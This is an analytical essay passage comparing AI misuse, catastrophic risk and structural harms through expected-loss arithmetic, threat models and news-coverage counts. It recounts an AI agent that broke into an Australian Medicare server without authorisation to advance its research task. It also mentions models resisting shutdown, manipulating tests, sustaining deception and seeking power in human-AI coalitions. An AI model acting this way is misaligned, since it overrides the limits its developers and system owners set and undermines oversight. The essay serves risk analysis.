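| 1 in 1,000,000 | $8 billion | One tenth |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | Ten times |

If the yearly probability of the catastrophe is one in 10,000 rather than one in a million, its expected harm goes from a tenth of the certain harm to ten times as much. Nobody has the records to tell those two probabilities apart, as an insurer could with house fires.

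Experts disagree even more widely. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent and a group of concerned experts put it at 25 percent, a 250-fold difference. Spread evenly over 75 years, these probabilities come to about one in 75,000 and one in 300 a year. With the values above, the expected annual loss is about $27 trillion on the concerned group's estimate and about $107 billion on the sceptics', which is still more than H. On these assumptions, even someone very sceptical about extinction would have to rank it alongside crime.

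But the break-even probability depends heavily on the assumptions. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a catastrophe, but at $1 million a life it would cost $10 trillion, and its break-even probability would be 0.8 percent a year, or one in 125. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction makes L larger and the break-even probability smaller. Some readers will object to pricing lives at all.

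### What an extra billion would avert

Where attention should go depends on how much harm the next hour or dollar would avert, so even a correct estimate of expected loss wouldn't be enough to decide it.

Suppose a government has an extra $1 billion to spend this year. Spending it on fraud investigators and better checks at banks would reduce the certain harm by 5 percent, which is worth $4 billion. Suppose the yearly probability of catastrophe is one in 10,000, so the expected loss is ten times the certain harm. If researchers have little idea how to reduce that probability, the money might cut it by only a thousandth of its value, which is worth $0.8 billion. The government should then spend the money on fighting fraud, even though the expected loss from catastrophe is larger.

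The reverse is just as possible. Fraud teams may already be so large that the extra billion reduces harm by only 1 percent, or $0.8 billion. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe is only one in a million, but hardly anyone has taken basic precautions, and the billion would pay for enough of them to halve it. That reduction is worth $4 billion, so the money should go to preventing the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe's expected loss is a tenth of H.

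Advocates of early attention tend to think their situation resembles the second case, partly because of timing. Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's observation that future choices about technology "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". It is easier to require secure testing while a few companies are training the most powerful models than after hundreds have built their businesses around insecure methods. Critics can reply that early work is also the most likely to be wasted, because the people doing it have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. Nobody has measured how much an extra billion would reduce the risk, so neither side can prove its case from expected losses alone.

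### Probabilities that nobody can measure

This arithmetic requires a value for p, and many critics think any value is made up. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate p.

Price replies that this is a difference of degree. NASA had no large statistical trials of shuttle launches in freezing weather either, only engineers with an informed opinion, and managers still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing has risks of its own, people can't avoid the choice by refusing to estimate. That seems right, but it doesn't justify trusting the estimate to within a factor of 100.

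Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is often the wrong thing to ask for, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of one sixth, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so what Lohn calls Plausibility is four sixths. If you had to give one probability, you might say one third, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you saw those too, all three numbers would be the same.

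For AI, this means asking experts to divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 100 percent: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25 percent might be 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't, with no ignorance. Another might be 0.1 percent certain that it will, 0.3 percent certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6 percent. Lohn calculates the probability from the two certainties alone, so the second expert's is also 25 percent (0.1 out of 0.4). A minister who hears "25 percent" from both would miss that the first expert's answer is a reason to restrict the dangerous work, while the second's is mainly a reason to fund research.

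Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned experts could agree completely about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the reassuring evidence is. Suppose both groups are 0.05 percent certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the sceptics are 49.95 percent certain that it won't, their probability is 0.1 percent. If the concerned experts are only 0.15 percent certain that it won't, theirs is 25 percent. The real groups probably disagreed about more than the reassuring evidence. The concerned experts were impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics by how slowly sweeping changes usually happen.

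The method has weaknesses, some of which Lohn acknowledges. An expert's judgment of how strong the evidence is can be as unreliable as an expert's probability estimate. The results also depend on how analysts interpret and combine the answers. For example, two independent experts might be 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the combination rule.

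High Plausibility is also easy to reach. A danger that nobody has studied scores close to 100 percent because nobody has found evidence against it. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy. But any other unexamined fear would also score high, so a high score is a better reason to investigate a danger than to prioritize it over fraud.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

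If a severe enough catastrophe deserves attention even when it is unlikely, it can seem that no probability is too low. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Pascal's mugging, a version of Pascal's wager without the infinite loss. A stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill more people than have ever lived. If he names a large enough number, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth outweighs the money. The same reasoning would forbid almost any technology, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster.

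Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and gives two answers. The first is that we can rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which rules out the stranger. The second is that the mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for disaster are "very far from tiny". The figures Lohn reports support this. In one study, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent, or about one in 260, for extinction from AI by 2100. Even the sceptics' estimate of one in 1,000 is far higher than the chance that the stranger can do magic.

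But these are probabilities that the catastrophe will happen. The probability that a particular law or grant will prevent it may be thousands of times smaller, and when advocates multiply that probability by eight billion lives to justify the grant, the worry about mugging applies again. It helps to ask what each measure would do if the catastrophe never came. Better security at AI laboratories, for example, would also keep criminals from stealing models, so the case for it doesn't rest entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of lives.

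### Long chains of assumptions

Catastrophic scenarios are hard to refute, and critics attack them on this ground. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most of them depend on a series of assumptions: that people can create a superintelligence, that it escapes human control, that it is centralised, that it becomes an agent with goals, and that it decides to destroy humanity. If each of these five steps has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is one in 100,000.

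The multiplication usefully corrects a vivid story, but it gives the probability of only that story. Other routes to catastrophe need fewer steps. A small group that made a biological weapon with an AI model's help would need no superintelligence, no escape and no decision by a machine to kill anyone. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed a system for designing medicines and got thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, but the catastrophic risk here comes from the kind of people that critics of doomsday talk want governments to watch.

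The other complaint is that when a critic shows that one step of a scenario is implausible, a determined advocate can always replace it. Price's rule about the burden of proof makes this worse, since no amount of reassuring evidence will satisfy someone who hasn't said what would be enough.

The best reply is to separate out the claims that researchers can test. Swoboda and colleagues set out one of the main ones, that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because it couldn't achieve the goal otherwise. If realistic tests showed this tendency growing as systems became more capable, sceptics should raise their estimates of how likely a takeover is, and if the tendency didn't appear, people who fear a takeover should lower theirs. Such tests leave much unresolved. Lohn mentions evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85 percent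 of the time, but notes that experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

### The Medicare portal

Critics have called catastrophic scenarios speculative since the debate began. In an April 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell described the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". She didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Since then, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have broken into other organisations' computers without any malicious user asking them to.

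One of these break-ins took place in Australia on 19 June 2026, between about four and five in the morning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent obtained data that was not meant to be public.

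OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. It also found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He later described the direct implications as "minor" but warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

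The people involved reacted slowly. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

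The agent in Australia was working on the task people had given it, by means they hadn't authorised, and it read some files and left. This was not misuse, since nobody intended any harm. It was not loss of control in the full sense either, since there is no sign that anyone tried to stop the agent and failed. An incident like this would become a catastrophe only if the agent kept its access, spread to other systems, survived attempts to shut it down, and did damage on a scale from which people couldn't recover.

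It is therefore no longer speculative that an AI agent will break into a government computer because doing so helps with its task, or that its developer may not notice for weeks. It is still speculative that an agent would try to kill large numbers of people, or that it could succeed. Of the five assumptions in the chain, the one that AI would become an agent has largely come true. A sceptic who gave each step a 10 percent chance should now treat that one as nearly certain, which raises the combined probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The final step, the decision to destroy humanity, is as uncertain as before.

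People also learned from the incident, which would be impossible after an extinction. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the government rapidly when a model acts against its developers' intentions. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model.

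If small failures come first, societies can learn from them instead of relying on speculation about large ones, provided the small failures resemble the large one and somebody notices them in time. A critic who takes this as a reason for patience has to assume both conditions hold. But OpenAI found this break-in nearly two months late, by searching old records.

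## The case for starting from the people who would do harm

People who hold the third position start with those who might do harm, rather than with what the most capable AI model might make possible. For biological weapons, they ask who would want one, what those people hope to achieve, what they can already do, and what AI would add. The same questions apply to a gang that clones voices, a hostile intelligence service or a violent former partner.

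Starting from the people who would do harm often reveals ways to stop them that don't involve changing the AI model. For example, a gang that clones a boss's voice to get money out of an employee already has phone numbers and bank accounts, and uses AI for the voice. The gang still needs a bank to release the money, so a bank that puts a hold on large payments to unfamiliar accounts can stop the theft even if the imitation is perfect.

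*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the path to doing harm as a ladder. Each actor already has some rungs, AI supplies others, and any still missing keep the actor from doing harm. A test showing that a model can answer hard biology questions is therefore of little use for judging danger until someone works out which actors lacked those answers but had most of the other things they needed.

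*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the investigation of misuse into three stages: whether a system can do a given harmful thing, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether people use it that way in practice. Testers can examine the first before a company releases the system. But the likelihood of misuse also depends on people's skills, resources and intentions, which are hard to discover, and evidence of actual use is incomplete because criminals hide what they do.

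### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI a formula that American security agencies commonly use:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. It requires both intent and capability, so a chemist who could make a poison but has no wish to hurt anyone is not a threat, nor is someone who wants to poison people but doesn't know how. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let actors succeed, such as an outdated server or a payments clerk in a hurry. Consequence is the resulting harm, including any that spreads from the first victim to others.

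Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Polio vaccination greatly reduced the number of people the virus could infect, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines between governments made a misunderstanding less likely to start a nuclear war, and later treaties limited the arsenals and so the damage a war could do.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, funded this work, though the views are the writers' own. People can evidently be concerned about uncontrollable AI and also interested in human attackers.

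### The actors and what they want

States come first in the Federation of American Scientists' survey of actors. The major powers are building AI into intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and military targeting, partly because each fears that a rival will do so first. Some smaller powers hope AI will make up for weak conventional forces. The war in Ukraine has pushed both sides to experiment with autonomous weapons faster than they might have in peacetime.

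Criminal groups may use AI to commit more fraud and break into more computers. Terrorists may use it for propaganda, recruitment, surveillance and choosing targets. Most AI companies and open-source programmers intend no harm, but they can still make AI capabilities available to people they would never choose to help, because companies want market share and quick releases, and open-source programmers want everyone to have access.

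Some actors are hard to classify. A government can hire contractors or encourage volunteer hackers and then deny involvement. It can also use the same commercial tools as everyone else, which makes its attacks look like ordinary crime.

For all these actors, the report treats AI mainly as a way to strengthen existing means of coercion, rather than as a source of wholly new forms of violence. In biology, for example, AI makes the necessary knowledge easier to get, but the laboratory work remains difficult. It is hard to find out what a particular actor can already do, because states and companies exaggerate their AI capabilities to deter enemies or attract investors, and conceal them to keep an advantage.

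The report also warns against studying actors one at a time, because the most significant threats are likely to come from their interactions. A government might mistake a criminal gang's attack on its power grid for the work of a rival state and retaliate. Neither the gang nor the rival wanted a war, so an analyst who examined each one's intentions separately would miss the danger.

Policymakers can use five questions from the report to expose the assumptions in a proposal. Take a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download:

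- Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
- What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons support the ban? Is a downloadable model more like published software or enriched uranium?
- Which risk or opportunity is the ban about?
- What evidence would support or undermine the belief that this risk exists?
- Will that evidence arrive in time to change course, and can anyone speed it up?

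The last question leaves room for the argument that governments must sometimes act before they have proof. But only the first question is about actors, and it covers only what kind of thing the actor is. A supporter of the ban could answer "people" without saying whether that means a lone student or an army.

### How much AI adds

A threat can be serious without AI making it much worse. To separate the two, let N be the number of people or groups who might attack, and t the chance that each tries in a given year. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, and each success does damage D. The expected yearly harm is N × t × p₀ × D without AI and N × t × p₁ × D with it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the harm that AI adds:

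Added risk = N × t × (p₁ − p₀) × D

The numbers below are invented. They describe a large population of fraudsters and a handful of groups seeking mass casualties, with each life again valued at $1 million.

| | Fraudsters | Groups seeking mass casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100,000 | 10 |
| Chance that each tries this year | 80% | 4% |
| Chance of success without AI | 20% | 0.1% |
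| Chance of success with AI | 30% | 0.6% |
| Damage per success | $25,000 | $100 billion (100,000 deaths) |
| **Added risk per year** | **$200 million** | **$200 million** |

The totals are equal, but in one case AI causes 8,000 extra successful frauds every year, while in the other it causes, on average, one extra attack every 500 years, which kills 100,000 people.

The fraud total is large because there are so many fraudsters, while the ten groups' total is large because a single success would do so much harm. Police prevent an average of $2,000 of added harm a year by stopping one fraudster and $20 million by breaking up one of the ten groups. Finding and watching individuals is therefore worth a great deal of effort when they might belong to such a group, while fraud calls for measures that work on thousands of attempts at once, such as payment checks.

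Restricting an AI model could be a much stronger answer to terrorism than to fraud, because a larger share of the fraud would happen without AI. Fraudsters in this example would steal $400 million a year anyway, and AI raises the total to $600 million. Even if AI companies could shut out every fraudster, two-thirds of the fraud would remain. A banking rule that recovered half of all stolen money would save $300 million, compared with $200 million for a perfect restriction on AI. For the mass-casualty groups, AI raises the expected harm from $40 million to $240 million, so denying them AI would remove five-sixths of it.

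The fraud column is more reliable, however, because banks and police could estimate its figures from thousands of cases. Nobody has comparable records for groups seeking mass casualties. If the chance that each group tries is 0.4 percent rather than 4 percent, the added risk falls to $20 million. Estimates that start from a specific attacker can therefore still rely on guesswork, as estimates of extinction do.

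The formula also assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. Suppose AI lets each active fraudster run ten schemes a year instead of one, but the schemes are sloppier and only 5 percent succeed. The yearly loss rises from $400 million to $1 billion. Because the formula counts one attempt per active fraudster, it would include the lower success rate but not the extra schemes, and would show AI reducing the loss by $300 million.

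Researchers who model cyberattacks avoid this mistake by letting more of the factors vary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, and compares the result with a baseline of little or no AI. It distinguishes between attacks becoming more successful, becoming more numerous, and reaching richer and better-defended victims. A companion work, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains where the numbers come from. Experts estimate how evidence such as a model's test scores should change each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible results instead of one falsely exact figure.

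AI may lead unskilled people to try intrusions that only elite hackers attempted before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that most of these newcomers will fail, so their success rate would be lower than the experts' even though AI has added to the harm. The paper also considers fully autonomous attacks, in which one person could launch many times more attempts than a human team. The amount of crime might then depend more on what AI can do than on how many criminals there are, and the police would learn much less from counting criminals.

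For rare, deadly attacks, AI could add more to the expected harm by creating new attackers than by helping existing groups. If AI gave 90 more groups the same intent and abilities as the ten in the table, the expected harm would rise from $240 million to $2.4 billion. But AI can spread ability much more easily than the wish to kill thousands of strangers. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events to estimate how overall risk would change if more science graduates could make pathogens. Experts still disagree about how seriously to take the threat from such people, especially when they act alone.

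None of these calculations requires an AI that can do everything a person can. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a malicious expert using a model that is powerful in biology and poor at everything else. It treats loss of control as an exception that requires general intelligence, but predicts that the first society-wide harm will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area. An attack like the one in the example would still require an expert who wants to kill and can get everything the model can't provide.

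### Defences outside the model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside AI models. A marketing department and a fraudster might request a persuasive email in the same words. Whether the email does harm depends on how it is used, and the model has no information about that. Developers therefore can't train the model to refuse the fraudster without also hindering honest users. Refusals can deter casual offenders, but determined ones break the task into innocent-looking pieces.

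Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological weapons by placing checks where people order materials. They also want defenders to have powerful AI. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software. A model that refused to look for flaws would be useless for this, and a determined attacker could still train one that didn't refuse.

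Their argument about missing context is right about a single request, but a company that runs a model can often see the customer's other requests too. A company that would see nothing suspicious in one persuasive email can notice when the same customer asks for a thousand, each impersonating a different company's boss. Monitoring accounts is a defence outside the model, but only AI companies can provide it, and only for closed models.

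Defences of this kind also improve faster against common crimes than against rare ones. People who run email filters see new fraud every day and adjust. A firm that screens orders for dangerous biological material might not learn that its checks had failed until after an attack.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers justify limits on what AI companies may release. They object that such limits burden the companies that make tools instead of the people who misuse them. They also say that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't delay misuse for long. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

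They also concede a good deal. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because companies must reorganise to use it, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. This gives Thompson's side a good answer. A few months of restrictions are valuable if hospitals use them to repair their systems, so the two sides' remedies work better together. And if governments won't pay for the repairs, restrictions may be the only protection available, even though they are temporary.

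### Attackers adapt

The main weakness of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is that it treats them as independent. Unlike natural hazards such as floods, people who intend harm look for weak points, as a burglar looks for the lowest part of a wall, so the threat depends partly on the vulnerability.

Suppose a bank's fraud checks fail on half of all days, and a gang attacks on half of all days, stealing $1 million if the checks are down. Multiplying the averages (½ × ½ × $1 million) gives an expected loss of $250,000 a day. But with the same averages, the expected loss is $500,000 a day if the gang knows when the checks are down and attacks only then, and zero if it has bad information and always picks the wrong day.

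In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula for ignoring such correlations. Cox added that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that a defender can't use them to work out how best to divide a budget. Cox recommends instead predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence with those responses in mind.

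Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how the difference can change a decision. In their example, an attacker can strike one of two targets, A or B, which might be port cities. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success at A and a 60 percent chance at B. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

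A conventional analysis would put all the protection at B, because B is the better bet for the attacker. That would be right if the attacker's research could reveal little. Suppose, though, that the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, with a 30 percent chance of success. Defending only B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Defending both saves 576,000, made up of 480,000 at B (0.6 × 800,000) and 96,000 at A (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The defender therefore has to consider what the attacker might learn, and AI that is good at research could change that.

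Publishing a ranking of threats can make the ranking wrong. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who avoids whatever attack the defender's experts rank as most likely, assuming the defender is ready for it. Another attacker might choose whatever attack the experts say is most likely to succeed. Brown and Cox advise choosing a defence that limits the worst expected loss across everything the attacker might plausibly know.

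The same problem affects the fraud example. If banks get better at stopping gangs that impersonate bosses, some gangs will impersonate grandchildren instead, and the rule will save less than the expected $300 million. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that analysts can also underrate a defence if they forget that it may persuade some attackers to give up.

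The council still thought threat, vulnerability and consequence a reasonable way to break a risk into parts and organise information. But except for natural disasters, it found none of the department's methods good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. The Federation of American Scientists likewise calls the formula a heuristic rather than a law of nature. The worked example above can therefore show that payment checks and infiltrating terrorist groups act on different factors, but it can't prove that the two dangers deserve equal budgets.

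### Attackers nobody expected

Analysts who ask who would do harm naturally look at who has done it before, which works well for fraud. But the National Research Council found that there is essentially no historical record for kinds of terrorist attack that are extremely rare or have never happened. Armies usually write down and practise how they intend to fight, whereas a terrorist group's methods vary more, and a few people who want to stay hidden may choose its plan.

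New technology can also create new attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A list of hostile armies and professional criminals would have left them out. They had little money and no organisation behind them, and before the internet they could not have done comparable damage.

A defender can reduce this problem by starting from the target as well as the attacker. A hospital that fixes the security flaws in its computers is safer from teenagers, gangs and foreign spies. This is a strong argument for resilience, but it also limits the third position, since the hospital can do much of the work without identifying likely attackers.

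### When no person intends the harm

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website is hard to fit into this approach. If threat is intent multiplied by capability, and nobody intended harm, then the threat and the risk were both zero, even though the break-in happened. The formula can cover such cases only if "intent" includes any goal that leads a system to do damage, whether or not someone wanted the damage.

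The Federation of American Scientists does allow that AI itself could be a threat actor. The worry is that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running. In controlled demonstrations, some models have resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of a test. Critics reply that the experimenters often set up artificial situations that encouraged this behaviour, so the results don't show that it would arise by itself in ordinary use.

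Narayanan and Kapoor put this danger last. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call a risk speculative when we don't know whether its true level is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen. They think catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals is speculative in this sense. By their definition, however, some misuse risks are speculative too. Research could settle whether a particular model gives terrorists any useful help with a biological weapon, and trials have begun to measure this.

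Like Richards and his co-authors in Noema, they expect defences against misuse to help against misaligned AI too. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejecting the idea that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without giving them the right goals. Fixing the Medicare website would have kept out both a criminal and OpenAI's agent. But a system far more capable than its guards might find flaws that no criminal could, and then defences built against criminals would not be enough to stop it.

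In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The harmful task comes from a person in misuse and from the AI agent itself in misalignment, but Ngo argued that the two cases may look identical after that. The technical work on them also overlaps. For instance, companies need to monitor both users and AI systems, and detecting a model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave when given a signal is much like detecting one that is hiding its own aims.

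Ngo would instead look for a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know whether the people or the machines are in charge, and Ngo thinks they usually don't need to. This is more persuasive for someone trying to contain an attack in progress than for a court or a police force. The threat of prison may deter a person but would not obviously deter a machine, and the remedy for a badly designed agent is to redesign it. Most fraudsters also fall outside the definition, since they want money rather than power.

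Ngo's best example supports asking who the attacker is. If the danger is that terrorists will use AI to build biological weapons, governments have a reason to keep powerful models from the public. If the danger comes from states, Ngo suggests the conclusion may be the opposite. A state will have its own AI whatever the rules are, and freely available models could help everyone else defend themselves. The term "biological misuse" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

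### Who counts as a bad actor

Few people object when the police call a fraudster a criminal, but it is much harder to agree on which governments are dangerous. American officials see China's progress in AI as a challenge to their country's lead, while China, according to the Federation of American Scientists, wants economic modernisation and independence from foreign technology. The same military program can look like defence to the country that runs it and a threat to its neighbour, so a government that draws up its own list of dangerous actors will probably leave itself off.

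Governments can also misidentify the people who would do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the United States once restricted encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

Companies raise a different problem because it is unclear which of them count as bad actors. Ngo includes corporations that break the law among the possible misaligned coalitions, next to terrorist groups. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*. They worry about people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or attacks on democracy, but they think the most common danger is ordinary business practice that makes inequality worse. Much of that is legal, and the managers responsible may think they are just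 doing their jobs. Counting these managers as bad actors would make the term cover most of what the 2023 critics meant by structural harm, but if they are left out, an approach that starts by looking for attackers will miss some of the people with the most power to do damage.

It would be fairer to define the harmful act first and then apply the definition to everyone. A rule against using AI to impersonate people for money could cover a gang, a company and a spy agency. The powerful would still influence which acts become crimes, but a government that excuses its own agencies would at least have to write the exception down, where others could challenge it.

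## Which dangers the news and the public attend to

Researchers who counted news articles published up to October 2024 found that misuse got more attention than catastrophe. The complaint that catastrophe crowds out misuse assumes the reverse. Polls from autumn 2026 show that most Americans, when asked, say they are concerned about human survival, but more worry about people using AI to do harm.

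### The news in six countries

The most detailed count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for English-language articles containing any of 40 AI-related terms. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024 in outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and the researchers managed to download 31,252 of them. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described AI's effects on people or society and summarise every negative effect. This left 12,385 articles, which described 36,793 negative effects.

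GPT-4o also sorted the effects into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On a sample of 300 effects that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Each article counted towards every category of effect it mentioned.

| Country | Malicious use | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
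|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% |

Malicious use, which includes disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation, was the most common category in four of the six countries. It came second in the United States and South Africa, behind harms such as inequality, economic disruption and environmental damage. It also came second overall, because American outlets published 7,893 of the articles, nearly two-thirds of the total.

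Extinction and loss of control belong to the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Its share was highest in Israel, at 21.4 percent, and in the United States, at 20.0 percent. The share for malicious use was at least 31 percent in every country. So even if every article in the safety category had been about extinction, more articles would still have mentioned malicious use.

### What the categories contain

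Many articles in the safety category were not about extinction. In the American sample, outlets with a right-wing bias tended to write about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control, while outlets with a left-wing bias wrote about failings such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails". So less than 20 percent of the American articles were about catastrophe, but the figures don't show how much less.

The malicious-use category has a similar problem, because it includes political complaints that few readers would group with voice-cloning gangs. Right-biased outlets mentioned malicious use most often, in 43.1 percent of their articles, but some of those mentions were allegations that the government was using AI to "push a leftist agenda". Left-biased outlets mentioned it in 36.2 percent of theirs, including complaints that AI was promoting a far-right agenda on social media. They seldom reported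 that AI might advise terrorists on biological weapons, which would count as both misuse and a catastrophic scenario.

These political complaints probably don't change the ranking. Left-biased outlets published about 12 percent of the American articles and right-biased outlets about 6 percent. Even if none of their articles on malicious use concerned real misuse, the category's share of American articles would fall only from 31 percent to about 24 percent, still above the safety category's 20 percent. Outlets closer to the center may have printed such complaints too, but they would have had to do so often to reverse the ranking.

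The researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so the sample mostly represents free news. Counting articles also ignores prominence. A front-page interview about the end of humanity and a short item about a phishing scam each count once, although far more people may remember the interview.

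Searching the news for AI terms probably undercounts stories about misuse. A story about extinction by AI will always mention AI, but a local report about a pensioner who sent money to a fake grandson may not, because the reporter or the victim may not know that software produced the caller's voice. The search would then miss the report, even though its readers are attending to a crime committed with AI.

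### Other counts

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) widened the search to 27 countries and gave existential risk its own category, which covered extinction, loss of control that leads to war, and AI systems whose aims conflict with human interests. Of 16,312 articles that reported negative effects, 7.24 percent mentioned something in this category. Economic risks appeared in 25.3 percent, deception and manipulation, especially in politics, in 18.5 percent, privacy problems in 13.6 percent, and discrimination in 13.0 percent. The structural harms that critics in 2023 said the extinction warnings obscured therefore also appeared in the news more often than extinction did.

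The 18.5 percent figure understates misuse, because the researchers counted some of it in other categories. They put voice cloning under legal and rights-related risks, and child abuse material under content safety, which accounted for 8.29 percent of articles. These percentages can't be added, since one article may appear in several categories.

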